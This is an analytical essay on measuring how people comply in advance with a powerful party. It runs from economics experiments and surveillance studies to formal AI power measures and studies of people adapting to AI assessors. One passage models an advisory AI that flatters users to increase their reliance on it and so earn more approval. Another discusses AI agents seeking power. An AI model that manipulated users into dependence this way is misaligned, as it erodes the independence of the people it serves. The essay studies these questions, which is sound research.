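In the ultimatum game, a proposer may make a generous offer because it seems fair or because the receiver might refuse a low one. The dictator game removes the right to refuse, so it is the counterfactual in which A, the receiver, loses the capacity to strike and B, the proposer, knows it. The average ultimatum offer minus the average dictator gift therefore measures how much the right to refuse raises offers, even if no receiver ever uses it.

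Suppose a proposer in an ultimatum game has $10 to divide and cares only about money. He thinks receivers would accept $2 half the time, $3 70% of the time, $4 95% of the time and $5 always. Those offers would leave him with an average of $4.00, $4.90, $5.70 and $5.00 respectively, so he offers $4. In a dictator game, where the receiver cannot refuse, he would give nothing, so the right to refuse raises his offer by $4. If his beliefs are accurate, receivers refuse that offer only 5% of the time. A second proposer might give $4 in either game because he thinks it is fair. An observer could tell the two proposers apart only by what they give in the dictator game.

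Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, compared ultimatum and dictator games, played with and without real money. With real money, the results of the two games differed significantly, so fairness alone could not explain the ultimatum offers. More than half of the dictators still gave something, but on average they gave considerably less than ultimatum proposers offered. Doubling the sum from $5 to $10 didn't change the results.

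Forsythe and colleagues got the same results when they repeated the paid games, but not when they repeated the unpaid ultimatum game. This is a reason for caution about studying anticipation by asking people how they would behave toward a powerful party, since their answers may be least reliable when that party's reaction matters.

Fear of refusal may not explain the whole difference between the games. A proposer may feel that a receiver who has a say deserves more, and would then offer more even if he were certain that any offer would be accepted. To check, an experimenter can ask proposers how likely they think each offer is to be refused. Asking receivers beforehand which offers they would refuse reveals A's whole policy and shows whether the proposers' fears were justified. Researchers can adapt the design to other expected reactions, including the verdict of an AI system.

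### Announcing an audit

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) changed expectations outside the laboratory, in more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Government auditors normally checked 4% of such projects, but Olken raised the chance of an audit to 100% in a randomly chosen group of villages. Olken measured missing spending as the difference between each road's official cost and independent engineers' estimate of its actual cost. The higher audit rate reduced missing spending by eight percentage points.

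Using engineers was essential. If Olken had relied on the auditors' findings, villages with more audits might have looked more corrupt simply because someone had examined their accounts. *Monitoring Corruption*, an earlier working paper with the same title, attributes the eight-point improvement to announcing the higher audit probability. But if auditors arrived before a road was finished, their work there could have caused some of the improvement.

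The experiment doesn't measure how much the usual 4% risk was already deterring people. If every percentage point of risk had the same effect, the existing risk would have been reducing missing spending by about a third of a point (8 ÷ 96 × 4). But people may respond to thresholds. Suppose an official can steal 10 and would lose 50 if an audit caught him. He steals until the risk passes 20%, so the 4% risk has no effect on him and the announcement stops him. A colleague who would lose 500 stops stealing once the risk passes 2%. She is honest both before and after the announcement, so the experiment doesn't detect the auditors' power over her. To measure that power, Olken would have needed another group of villages that expected no audits.

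Olken also tested whether ordinary villagers could monitor the projects. According to J-PAL, a research network that evaluates anti-poverty programs, some villages invited residents to meetings at which project leaders had to account for the money. Half of these villages also gave residents anonymous comment forms. These measures had little effect on average. They reduced missing wages but not missing materials, perhaps because workers know whether they were paid but can't easily tell how much gravel lies under a road. The contrast with the audits suggests that officials changed their behavior mainly when they expected to be caught, and that the audit announcement did more than remind them that somebody cared about corruption.

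### Reading Wikipedia after the Snowden leaks

Researchers can't randomly assign mass surveillance, but news can suddenly change what people expect from it. In June 2013, the press began reporting on documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about online surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) investigated whether people then avoided Wikipedia articles that might make them look suspicious. He chose 48 articles that matched terrorism keywords on a Department of Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million in all.

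Average monthly views were about 19% lower after the leaks. Because views may already have been rising or falling, Penney also fitted one trend line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after. The drop between them was more than 30% of May's views. The article on Hamas distorted this figure because its readership rose sharply during two conflicts in Gaza. Without that article, the drop was just under 25%. Among 30 articles that survey respondents had rated as more privacy-sensitive, the drop was 26%.

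Total traffic to English Wikipedia also fell that month, by 15%, so surveillance can't account for the whole drop in views of the 30 sensitive articles. Penney therefore compared them with articles that should not have worried anyone. The size of the effect depends heavily on which comparison we use.

| Comparison | Drop in comparison articles | Drop in sensitive articles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
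| Articles on infrastructure, such as "Bridge" | 2% | 26% | 24 points |
| Articles on domestic security agencies, after correcting for links between successive months | 7% | 25% | 18 points |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | 26% | 11 points |
| Articles on domestic security agencies, without that correction | 19% | 26% | 7 points |

Penney treated the 19% drop in views of the security articles as little evidence of an effect because it was not statistically significant. But a real drop can fail that test if the data are noisy. The relevant measure is how much further views of the sensitive articles fell than views of the others, and that difference ranges from slight to very large.

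The comparison became part of a legal dispute when the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA and used Penney as an expert. The government's expert, Salzberg (2019), objected in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* that the groups had followed different trends before the leaks. Views of the terrorism articles had been rising, views of the infrastructure articles had been falling, and views of the security articles had shown no clear trend. A group that followed a different trend before June 2013 is a poor guide to how views of the terrorism articles would have changed afterward without the leaks.

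Salzberg also found that 35 of the 48 articles had their busiest month before May 2013. When he moved the supposed turning point one month earlier and applied Penney's method, he found a reversal there too. The Boston Marathon bombing had taken place in April, so the later decline might simply have come from readers losing interest in the news.

Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, responded that a break in June fitted the data better than one in March, April or May in 46 of 48 tests. He also pointed out, correctly, that his hypothesis didn't require a peak in May, because a single news story can give an article its busiest month, and fear only has to lower views below what they would otherwise have been. But the better fit for June doesn't show what caused the change, and it doesn't answer Salzberg's more serious objection, which is to the comparison groups.

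Penney has weaker evidence for a lasting effect than for a sudden one. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) noted that the article view counts covered only desktop computers, while readers were gradually moving to phones. That gradual move could not cause a sudden drop in one group of articles, but it could explain part of the slow decline that followed. Penney contrasted the decline with rising total traffic across all platforms, which would hide any move to phones. He also reports that an earlier study found a 5% fall in sensitive Google searches, and that a study of Bing searches and the Tor privacy browser found that changes in behavior faded quickly.

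Even a precise estimate would not show that the NSA got what it wanted. There is no evidence that the agency wanted people to stop reading about dirty bombs, and an agency looking for terrorists might well prefer that they keep reading. If readers stayed away because they feared the agency's reaction, they were adjusting to it in advance, but the preference-flip effect could still be zero, so this looks more like mistaken anticipation than power.

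### A comparison group with less to lose

In a newer study, what A wanted is clearer and the comparison group is better. In early 2025, the US government began screening federal research grants, and the press published lists of words that agencies were flagging, including "women", "diversity" and "climate crisis". The screening didn't cover the working papers that economists post online before journals review them. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, examined 28,081 such papers from January 2020 to June 2026 to find out whether economists changed them anyway.

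They compared papers from American universities that relied heavily on federal research money with papers from those that relied on it less. Economists in both groups could read the same news, but the first group's universities had more to lose. The share of papers with a flagged word about gender, race or the environment in the abstract fell by 2.7 percentage points in the more dependent group relative to the other. That is a substantial change, since only about 11% of all the papers had such a word in the abstract. The two groups' shares had moved roughly in parallel before 2025, which was not true of Penney's groups. Papers from the less dependent universities showed no change relative to British ones.

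The result is not completely secure. When Rohner and colleagues classified authors by their own university instead of by where most of their team worked, the difference shrank to 1.2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

A cancelled grant can also end a project, which would be an effect of a visible act, not of anticipation. But the decline persisted when Rohner and colleagues left out every paper that acknowledged federal funding, and it did not deepen after universities announced layoffs, hiring freezes or cuts to doctoral admissions. Self-censorship is therefore a better explanation than lost grants, although economists may have been anticipating the reactions of their own administrators, who were worried about Washington. Administrators may also have told them privately to avoid certain words, which would not be advance compliance. Rohner and colleagues found that public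 changes to universities' diversity policies didn't explain the decline, but private advice would not appear in those records.

It is also unclear how much the government gained. About half of the decline came from papers mainly about gender, race or the environment, which suggests that some economists dropped these subjects. But for the environment, use of the flagged words fell while the share of papers on the topic hardly changed, though that estimate is imprecise. Some authors may have kept their subject and changed their vocabulary. Like Grey's secrecy toward Parliament, that would avoid a reaction without giving the other side what it wanted.

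### Did expectations change, and was that the reason?

These designs all depend on the event having changed what B expected, so an investigator should measure beliefs as well as behavior. The Intercept (2016) reported that 87% of Americans were aware of Snowden's revelations, but someone can know about surveillance without expecting to suffer from it. Penney asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew that the government was monitoring people online. On a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), the average was 2.62, below the midpoint. He also asked only once, so we can't tell from the answers whether anyone's expectations changed in June 2013.

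Researchers would do better to question the same people before and after an event, asking them to estimate how likely A is to notice a choice, how likely A is to react and how bad the reaction would be. If behavior changes mainly among people whose estimates rose, fear becomes a much more convincing explanation. Researchers can rarely arrange this before an unexpected event, but regular surveys may happen to contain suitable questions.

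News can also change behavior for reasons other than the reaction people expect. A list of flagged words might convince an economist that a subject has become unfashionable, and an announced audit might teach a village official which expenses count as misuse. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025), which presents a mathematical model of when people hide their dissent, treats the 2013 leaks as raising perceived surveillance while leaving the authorities' tolerance and the severity of punishment unchanged. But people who read about the leaks could have changed their beliefs about all three, even if actual tolerance and punishment stayed the same.

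An experimenter can separate the effect of knowing A's wishes from the effect of expecting A's reaction by giving everyone the same information and varying only whether A can react. Suppose researchers tell all the officials in a ministry that the minister dislikes a certain kind of project, then tell half of them, truthfully, that the minister will never see who proposed what. If the officials whose names stay hidden propose more of these projects, the difference comes from the reaction the other officials expect. If the groups behave alike, the officials may be deferring to the minister's judgment or may not believe the promise of secrecy, and the researchers should ask them which.

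### Adjusting before the official date

People who anticipate a reaction may also anticipate the rule that makes it possible. Suppose a legislature votes in January to give A a veto from July. B proposes X in 80% of cases before the vote, 50% between the vote and July, and 40% afterward. Comparing the months just before and just after July shows a fall of 10 points, although the veto reduced B's proposals by 40 points. If B instead rushes to get X through before July and proposes it in 95% of cases that spring, the same comparison overstates the effect, showing a fall of 55 points.

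An investigator should therefore find out when B could first have expected the change, and exclude the period between then and the official start from the "before" figure. For the flagged words, a Senate committee report had included a similar list in October 2024, before the presidential election. Rohner and colleagues found no sign that the more dependent universities were pulling back between 2020 and 2023. But they used the whole of 2024 as their base year, so if economists at those universities began changing their papers after the election, the comparison with 2024 would slightly understate the response.

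### When everyone has already adapted

A sudden event reveals only the additional compliance it causes. Suppose 100 people would read an article if nobody were watching. Forty already stay away because they assume the government monitors them, and another 10 stop after a leak confirms it. The leak reduces readership from 60 to 50, or about 17%, but surveillance is keeping away half of the 100. If all 50 had assumed from the start that they were monitored, a study of the leak would have found no effect.

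Rohner and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show whether scholars were already censoring themselves before 2025. This limit is most serious for the relationships Friedrich's rule is meant to explain, in which everyone has known for years what A would do. In Gary, people had long known how much the town depended on U.S. Steel, and their expectations may never have changed suddenly before the ordinance.

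The alternative is to remove the threat, but a B who has long feared A may be slow to believe that it has gone. B may also keep complying out of habit after the fear has passed. An official who has spent twenty years writing plans to please the minister may have no others ready when the minister loses the power to punish him. Newcomers are more informative because they have no such habits. An investigator could wait to tell some new officials about the minister's reputation until they had submitted their first plans, and compare those plans with the plans of recruits who had heard about it on their first day.

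## What formal AI measures record when people comply in advance

An experiment on newly hired officials needs several months and a cooperative ministry, and its result may apply only to that ministry. AI researchers have instead defined power mathematically, so that anyone with a model of a situation can calculate how much power each party has. They worry that AI systems will gain power over people, or that people will gradually lose theirs, and a calculation might give warning before anything dramatic happens.

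These measures don't count vetoes, so they should be better than the decision record at detecting power that nobody visibly uses. To check, suppose A in the X/Y example is an AI system that reviews a company's plans before they take effect, and B is the manager who submits them. As before, B prefers X but submits Y, because A would veto X nine times in ten.

This is advance deference to AI, which means complying in advance with the reaction or judgment one expects from an AI system. The preference-flip effect is 100 points, so a good measure of A's power should give A a high score. The calculations below apply the measures' definitions to a case their inventors did not have in mind.

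### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment in 2005. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. Channel capacity comes from communication theory. We treat the action as a message and ask how much of it someone could recover from the resulting state. The unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to tell two equally likely possibilities apart.

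Empowerment is the maximum of I(a; s′) over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. I(a; s′) is how much learning the action a reduces uncertainty about the later state s′.

Suppose B has submitted X. If A strikes half the time, the company ends up with X or Y with equal probability, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Learning whether A struck removes all of it, so A scores 1 bit. Now suppose B has submitted Y. A has nothing to strike, so Y takes effect whatever A does. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes that the capacity is zero when every action leads to the same next state, so B's compliance gives A a score of 0 bits.

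This result arises because B submits nothing A can act on, not because A is inactive. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) stresses that empowerment concerns the actions an agent could take, whether or not it takes them. An A that could strike but never does therefore still scores 1 bit whenever B submits X. In this respect empowerment improves on Dahl's M.

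Measuring A's empowerment earlier, before B has submitted anything, doesn't help, because B is then part of A's environment, and an accurate model of that environment predicts that B will submit Y. Suppose more generally that B submits X in a share q of cases, and that A sees each plan before deciding whether to strike. A has 1 bit of influence when B submits X and none when B submits Y, so its score is q bits. This calculation uses the version of empowerment in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026). That version lets an agent respond to what it has observed and counts the whole course of events.

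Empowerment gives its worst result for the most important comparison, between the two records with five reversals each. When B fears A, B picks X in only 5 of 100 decisions, and A scores 0.05 bits. When A seldom cares, B picks X every time, and A scores 1 bit. The A that seldom gets its way therefore scores 20 times as high as the A that always does.

We can fix the measure by counting A's choice of policy as its action. The policy is either to strike down every X or to let every X pass, and B learns it before submitting a plan. B submits Y under the first policy and X under the second, so the outcome shows which policy A chose, and A scores 1 bit again. If Y were worth 11 to B, B would submit Y under both policies and A would score 0. The revised measure therefore distinguishes fear from agreement, whereas ordinary empowerment is 0 in both cases.

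The repair also raises the question of who holds the power. An AI system may have no say over its own policy. If its developer decides during training how it will treat plans like X, and then publishes the rule, the developer is the one choosing between the two policies, so the bit belongs to the developer. B may see this as deferring to the AI system, but an investigator should find out who could change the policy.

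Empowerment also depends on which differences between outcomes the modeler includes. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future state an agent cares about. If A strikes down X nine times in ten and B's sensor registers only which plan takes effect, B's own empowerment is about 0.055 bits, because submitting X nearly always ends in Y. If the sensor also registers whether A struck, B scores a full bit, because the result then shows exactly what B submitted. It would be strange to conclude from this higher score that B has lost nothing, since the increase comes only from counting B's ability to provoke a strike.

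### Turner's POWER

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) wanted to prove that highly capable AI agents would tend to seek power under many different goals. They defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and wrote their measure in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word.

The model is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available to the agent, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action. A goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state. For each reward function, we work out the optimal value, which is the most reward the agent could expect to collect from its present state if it followed the best policy and counted later rewards for less. Averaging this over many possible reward functions gives a first version of the measure.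 Turner and colleagues then subtract the reward for the starting state, which the agent didn't choose, and rescale the result so that it stays finite for a very patient agent:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the current state, γ is the discount rate, R is the reward function and V* is the optimal value under R. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random draw. An agent that can stay or move permanently to one other state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

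In a simpler version, which is enough for the X/Y example, A wants X or Y with equal probability and scores 1 if it gets what it wants and 0 otherwise. After B submits X, A can get either plan, so it averages 1. After B submits Y, A succeeds if it wants Y and fails if it wants X, so it averages 0.5. A bystander with no control over anything would also average 0.5.

The POWER calculation varies A's goal but holds fixed the transition function, which includes B's behavior. When we ask how A would do if it wanted X, B is still submitting Y out of fear of an A that wants Y. POWER therefore can't reveal anticipation, because B doesn't know that A's goal has changed.

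Suppose instead that B learns A's goal each time and adapts. B submits Y when A wants Y and is free to submit X when A wants X, so A's average success is 1. In this repaired version, A's average success equals 0.5 plus half the preference-flip effect. If y and z are the probabilities of Y when A wants Y and when A wants X, the effect on the outcome is y − z and the average is (y + 1 − z)/2. The feared A therefore scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. An A that would strike three times in ten has an effect of 30 points and scores 0.65.

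Turner and colleagues' main definition would rank these two the other way round. It assumes that the agent follows the best policy for each goal, so it treats the second A as if it would strike every time it wanted Y. Since B submits X to this A, its POWER is 1. The feared A scores 0.5. (An appendix to the paper relaxes the assumption of optimal behavior, but B's behavior would still have to respond to A's goal.)

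The scores also depend on the choice of goals, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. If we thought A was 90% likely to want Y, the feared A and the bystander would both score 0.9, and the repair would add only 0.1. Barry would call most of that 0.9 luck. Equal weights on X and Y are best for detecting advance deference, because the case where A wants X then counts as much as the case where A wants Y.

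Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more power than another if it leads to states with higher POWER. Suppose B doesn't know A's habits and is about to submit X, which would leave A with a POWER score of 1. A then announces that it will strike down every X. B submits Y instead and A's score drops to 0.5, so by this definition the threat that made B comply counts as giving up power.

Measuring A before the announcement avoids part of this problem. If the model includes announcements as actions, A can make one if it wants Y or keep quiet if it wants X, so it scores 1 from the start. The problem remains when B learned of A's reputation from colleagues or the news, because A did nothing in the model to produce it. This doesn't affect the theorems, which concern what optimal agents would do in a given environment. But a safety team that flagged only actions that raised an AI system's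 POWER would overlook the announcement.

### An adviser that B doesn't consult

Many AI systems can only give advice, which people are free to ignore. Safety researchers call a system confined to answering questions an oracle, and they have long discussed whether this confinement would make it safe. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models how a person could lose power to an oracle.

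The central quantity is the influence coefficient, ε, which is the fraction of B's behavior that follows the advice. In each round, B does what the oracle's message directs with probability ε, and what B would have done anyway with probability 1 − ε. Oberman calls the second part B's default. The oracle's messages can also change ε itself:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Reliance fades at rate δ when nothing sustains it. It grows at a rate η that depends on how strongly the message encourages dependence, and growth slows as ε approaches 1. Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later couldn't reconstruct the route alone.

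Oberman measures B's power and the oracle's power separately. B's power is the highest value B can guarantee by choosing a plan, whatever messages the oracle sends. The oracle's power is the most its messages could change the probability of any set of events from its probability under B's default.

Suppose B's default is X, worth 10, and the oracle can recommend Y, worth 6. If ε is 0.4, the oracle can make B pick Y 40% of the time, so its deviation in one round is 0.4. B's guaranteed value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4, compared with 10 without the oracle. The model captures unused power to the extent that the guarantee is 8.4 even if the oracle always recommends X, because B would switch to Y 40% of the time if the oracle recommended it.

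Oberman also shows why it isn't enough to check ε only once, when a company releases the system. Suppose users reward the oracle with approval, and approve more of an oracle they rely on. In one example, a flattering message lowers the oracle's approval by 0.1 now but raises ε from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 to its approval in every later round. If each round counts 5% less than the one before, the extra approval adds up to 0.097 over 14 later rounds and 0.102 over 15. The oracle's best strategy is therefore never to flatter in a 15-round session, but to flatter in a 16-round one. Resetting the oracle's influence often enough would remove the incentive.

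Oberman does not model the case in which B never consults the oracle but picks Y because B assumes the oracle would recommend it. If B heard that the oracle would now recommend X, B would switch to X.

The oracle's messages have no effect on B, so ε is 0. Oberman requires any acceptable measure of the oracle's power to be exactly zero in that case, so the oracle scores zero by design. B also appears to have lost nothing, because B could still pick X and so has a guaranteed value of 10, although B actually gets 6. Oberman proves that the loss in guaranteed value can't exceed ε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount rate and B's payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. That limit is zero for B. The proof is sound, but it concerns someone who, unlike B, carries out their own best plan whenever they aren't following a message.

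The default can also conceal the deference. A researcher who sees B pick Y without consulting the oracle might conclude that B would have picked Y anyway. Suppose B consults the oracle on 20% of decisions and always follows it, and on the other 80% guesses what it would recommend and does that. The oracle could change B's choice by recommending X only when B consults it, so its deviation is 0.2. But if B would have picked X every time in a world without the oracle, the oracle has changed all of B's choices.

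This gap could widen as people get better at guessing. A driver who knows by heart which route the assistant would choose may stop asking. If ε starts at 0.8 and falls by 10% each round without a message, it is about 0.1 after 20 rounds. In the model, the driver has by then recovered their independence, but the actual driver still takes the same route. The model is right if the driver has come to prefer that route, and wrong if they would change routes on hearing that the assistant now recommends another.

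Oberman maps Dahl's definition of power onto this model by treating B's default as what B would "otherwise" do. The comparison is apt, and the model shares the weakness of Dahl's measure M, because B's behavior when the oracle is silent may already reflect what B expects the oracle to say.

Oberman says that the model covers people who comply with messages and leaves out those who use the advice to form a different plan, such as a driver who infers from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead. This restriction is reasonable when the aim is to limit the harm that messages can do. Oberman also argues that the default is observable in principle at the moment of release, because it is how the person acts without the oracle. That assumption was safer when AI advisers were new. Someone who has used several may have firm expectations about what a new one will recommend before it sends any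 messages.

Measuring the default among people who have never heard of the system would not be enough to fix the model. The oracle's deviation would still be zero, because its definition keeps B on the default whenever B isn't following a message. We would also have to count B's knowledge of how the oracle tends to answer as one of the ways the oracle influences B. The safeguards need attention too, because a cap on ε or a regular wipe of the system's memory would do nothing for someone whose ε is already zero.

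The guaranteed value is easier to extend. In the example where A reviews plans, we can count A's strikes among the things B has to guard against. B is then guaranteed only 2 by submitting X and 6 by submitting Y, so its guaranteed value is 6. That is 4 less than it would be without A, which is exactly what B gives up by complying. We can calculate this without any recorded strikes. However, B's guaranteed value is also 6 if A would never strike, and it is the same whether or not B actually holds back. It measures how exposed B is to A, which is useful to know but isn't evidence of advance compliance.

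### Measuring the power that people have left

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that AI systems should aim to increase human power. Their measure of power is roughly a count of how many different goals a person could achieve. It is the only measure considered here that depends explicitly on the person's expectations about the AI system.

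The first step is to model how B would act for each goal B might have. In this model, B assumes that the AI system will take the worst action for B's goal that it hasn't bound itself not to take. B then acts partly out of habit and partly by choosing what seems best. The second step is to calculate the probability V that B would achieve each goal, using what the AI system will really do. The last step combines the goals:

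B's power = log₂(sum of V² over all goals)

Squaring means that two goals B can certainly achieve count for more than four goals that B has an even chance of achieving. (Heitzig and Potham allow exponents other than 2, but use 2 in their experiments.)

Suppose A will never strike down X but hasn't promised not to, and B has no fixed habits. If B wants Y, B submits it and succeeds. If B wants X, B expects to fail whether it submits X or Y, because it expects A to strike down X. In the model, B then chooses at random and gets X half the time. B's power is log₂(1² + 0.5²) = 0.32 bits. If A binds itself never to strike and B knows it, B can achieve either goal for certain and has 1 bit. B's mistaken expectation of a strike therefore reduces its power by 0.68 bits.

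Heitzig and Potham work through a similar case with a robot that can do one of two tasks for a person. If the robot does one of them regardless of what the person wants, the person has 0 bits of power. If it commits to letting the person choose the task by pressing one of two buttons, a fully rational person has 1 bit. If it would respond to the buttons this way but never explains which is which, the person has to guess and has −1 bit. By this measure, the person has less power with an obedient robot they don't understand than with one that ignores their wishes.

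These results show that the measure can record harm that comes from what a person expects, even when the AI system does nothing. But Heitzig and Potham write that their assumption that people expect the worst is "not for realism". They adopted it to give an AI system a reason to make commitments. The assumption also doesn't produce deference, since B chooses between X and Y at random instead of settling on Y. This happens because the goals in the model are all or nothing and B loses no time or face from a strike.

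Deference can also come from habit. Suppose A has promised never to strike, but B submits Y out of habit 80% of the time and does what seems best the other 20%. If B wants X, B gets it 20% of the time, and B's power is log₂(1 + 0.04), or about 0.06 bits. B has lost nearly all of its power, even though A does nothing to stop B.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) keeps the formula for one person's power almost unchanged and derives it from general principles, such as that adding an unreachable goal shouldn't alter the result. But it no longer specifies what people expect from the AI system. Instead, the person who builds the model supplies a description of how people behave, given their goals, as an input to the measure.

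That description doesn't depend on the AI system's policy, which people can't observe, but it can include how people adapt to the system's past actions. For example, if A struck down several of B's plans last year, the model can represent B as more cautious this year. If B has only heard rumors about A, somebody has to add the effect of those rumors to the model.

The next table shows how much depends on this input. In every row, B can get Y by submitting it, and the table leaves out any discount for delay.

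| What A does | What the model assumes B submits when B wants X | Chance that B gets X | B's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never strikes | X | 100% | 1 bit |
| Strikes down X nine times in ten | X | 10% | 0.01 bits |
| Never strikes | Y | 0% | 0 bits |
| Strikes down X nine times in ten | Y | 0% | 0 bits |

Suppose a long record shows that A never strikes and B always submits Y. If B wanted X and was deferring, the third row applies and B has no power. If B wanted Y all along, and would have submitted X if B had wanted X, the first row applies and B has maximum power. So advance deference shows up as lost power only if the modeler already knows that it is deference.

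Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in the model of human behavior could lead an AI system to "wishful thinking" about how much power people have. One such error is easy to make when people defer in advance. A system that learned about people from records of their choices, and assumed that they choose what they want, would conclude that deferential users had lost no power. If its objective were to increase human power as measured this way, it would have no reason to help those users rely on it less.

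Work by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggests a way to look for the problem. They define goal revelation as the information an observer could gain about what a person wants by watching events. Suppose B is equally likely to want X or Y and can freely get either. If B always submits the plan B wants, an observer learns B's goal completely, so revelation is 1 bit. If B always submits Y, revelation is 0. If B submits X only one in five times when B wants X, and otherwise submits Y, revelation is about 0.11 bits.

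B's empowerment is 1 bit in all three cases, because empowerment depends on what B could do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that the behavior that maximizes empowerment is used only to score a situation and does not describe what the person will do. They also prove that revelation can't exceed empowerment. The gap between the two therefore measures options that B has but doesn't use to pursue B's goals. A gap close to 1 bit would give an investigator a reason to ask what was holding B back, though the answer might be habit or a third party rather than A.

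Revelation has limits of its own. It would still be 1 bit if an AI system reliably gave Y to everyone who asked for X, and X to everyone who asked for Y. Calculating it also requires knowing what B wanted on each occasion, or at least how often people in B's position want each plan. If B only ever wants Y, there is no goal to reveal, so the score is 0 even if B isn't deferring to anyone. In simulations of random situations, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that revelation, empowerment and the goal-based measure of power picked the same situation as best about as often as a coin flip would, so we can't assume that these measures will roughly agree in practice.

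None of the measures of human power shows who gained what B lost. B has 0 bits whether B gave up X for fear of A or because B misread A's wishes, though in the second case A gained nothing. To attribute the loss to A, we would have to recalculate B's power using how B would have behaved without ever hearing of A, and see whether it was higher.

### What each measure holds fixed

The results differ because each measure leaves something out of the comparison, usually the behavior that A's reputation has already changed in B. The table shows the results when B prefers X but chooses Y in advance. For the oracle's deviation and B's guaranteed value, B makes this choice without consulting the adviser.

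| Measure | What it holds fixed | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's empowerment | The plan B submits | 0 bits | Count A's choice of a publicly known policy as its action |
| A's POWER | B's behavior, while A's goal varies | 0.5, the same as a bystander | Let B learn each goal and adapt to it |
| The oracle's deviation | What B does without a message | 0 | Take the default from people who don't know of the system, and count knowledge of it as influence |
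| B's guaranteed value | B's readiness to carry out the best plan | 10, so no loss | Include A's strikes, and compare the guarantee with what B actually gets |
| Human power, as Heitzig and Potham define it | The description of B's behavior for each goal | 0 or 1 bit | Check the description against separate evidence of what B wants |

The repairs to empowerment and POWER assume that B becomes well informed, so they can overstate A's present power. Suppose A wants X, but B believes A wants Y and submits Y to please A. Repaired POWER gives A a score of 1 because B would follow A's wishes on learning them, but A currently gets the opposite of what it wants. The score is 0.5 if B's present beliefs are held fixed. Researchers should calculate both scores, since the difference shows how much power A would gain if B learned what A wants.

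All these repairs except the change to the guaranteed value need information about B that nobody can get by inspecting the AI system. Two companies could install identical copies of A, but managers at only the first might have heard that it rejects plans like X. Both copies would have the same capacity to strike, but only the first would get its way without acting. Records of past choices don't provide the missing information either, because they show how managers behave under the system's current reputation, and the calculation requires knowing how they would behave under a different one.

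## Evidence that people adjust to AI systems in advance

Experiments can supply some of the information that the formal measures lack, because a researcher can tell some people that an AI system will judge them and others that a person will. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 leave little doubt that people change their behavior when they think an AI system is involved, but why they do so is harder to establish.

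An applicant may rewrite a CV because screening software might reject it. A driver may take the route that a navigation assistant would choose, because the assistant has traffic data. A user may follow a chatbot's apparent preferences out of devotion. Friedrich's rule covers only the applicant, because the driver and the user do not expect the system to react.

### Applicants who expect an algorithm

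The largest set of experiments concerns job and college applications. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants. They suspected that people think AI systems value analysis over emotion and intuition, and would therefore present themselves as more analytical.

In one study, 1,789 online workers applied to join a pool of research participants. Admission depended on how they ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the analytical attributes add up to between 10, if they fill the top four places, and 26, if they fill the bottom four. The median total was 16 among workers who expected an algorithm to assess them and 18 among those who expected a person.

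This difference might arise simply because thinking about algorithms puts people in an analytical frame of mind, rather than because the workers were trying to suit the algorithm. So in another experiment Goergen and colleagues told a third group that it was wrong to think algorithms can't process emotion and intuition, and asked them to write why an algorithm might focus on these. The median score was 19 for people who expected an ordinary algorithm, 20 for those who expected a person, and 21 for the third group, so changing what people thought the algorithm focused on reversed the effect.

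That comes close to a preference-flip test, because the assessor was still an algorithm and only its supposed preferences changed. Participants may also have guessed from the instruction what answer the researchers wanted. But a milder instruction, which didn't mention intuition and asked people to consider how their expectations might be wrong, also removed the effect. The best explanation is therefore that people adapted to the judgment they expected.

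People also adapt to human assessors, though less than to AI. Participants rated how analytical their approach to tasks was on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.42 among those who were not told of any assessor, 5.60 among those who expected a human assessor and 5.85 among those who expected an AI. So about two fifths of the rise under AI assessment also occurred under human assessment. The remaining quarter of a point is small, but it can matter near a cutoff. Goergen and colleagues calculated that if an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would be accepted under AI assessment but not under human assessment.

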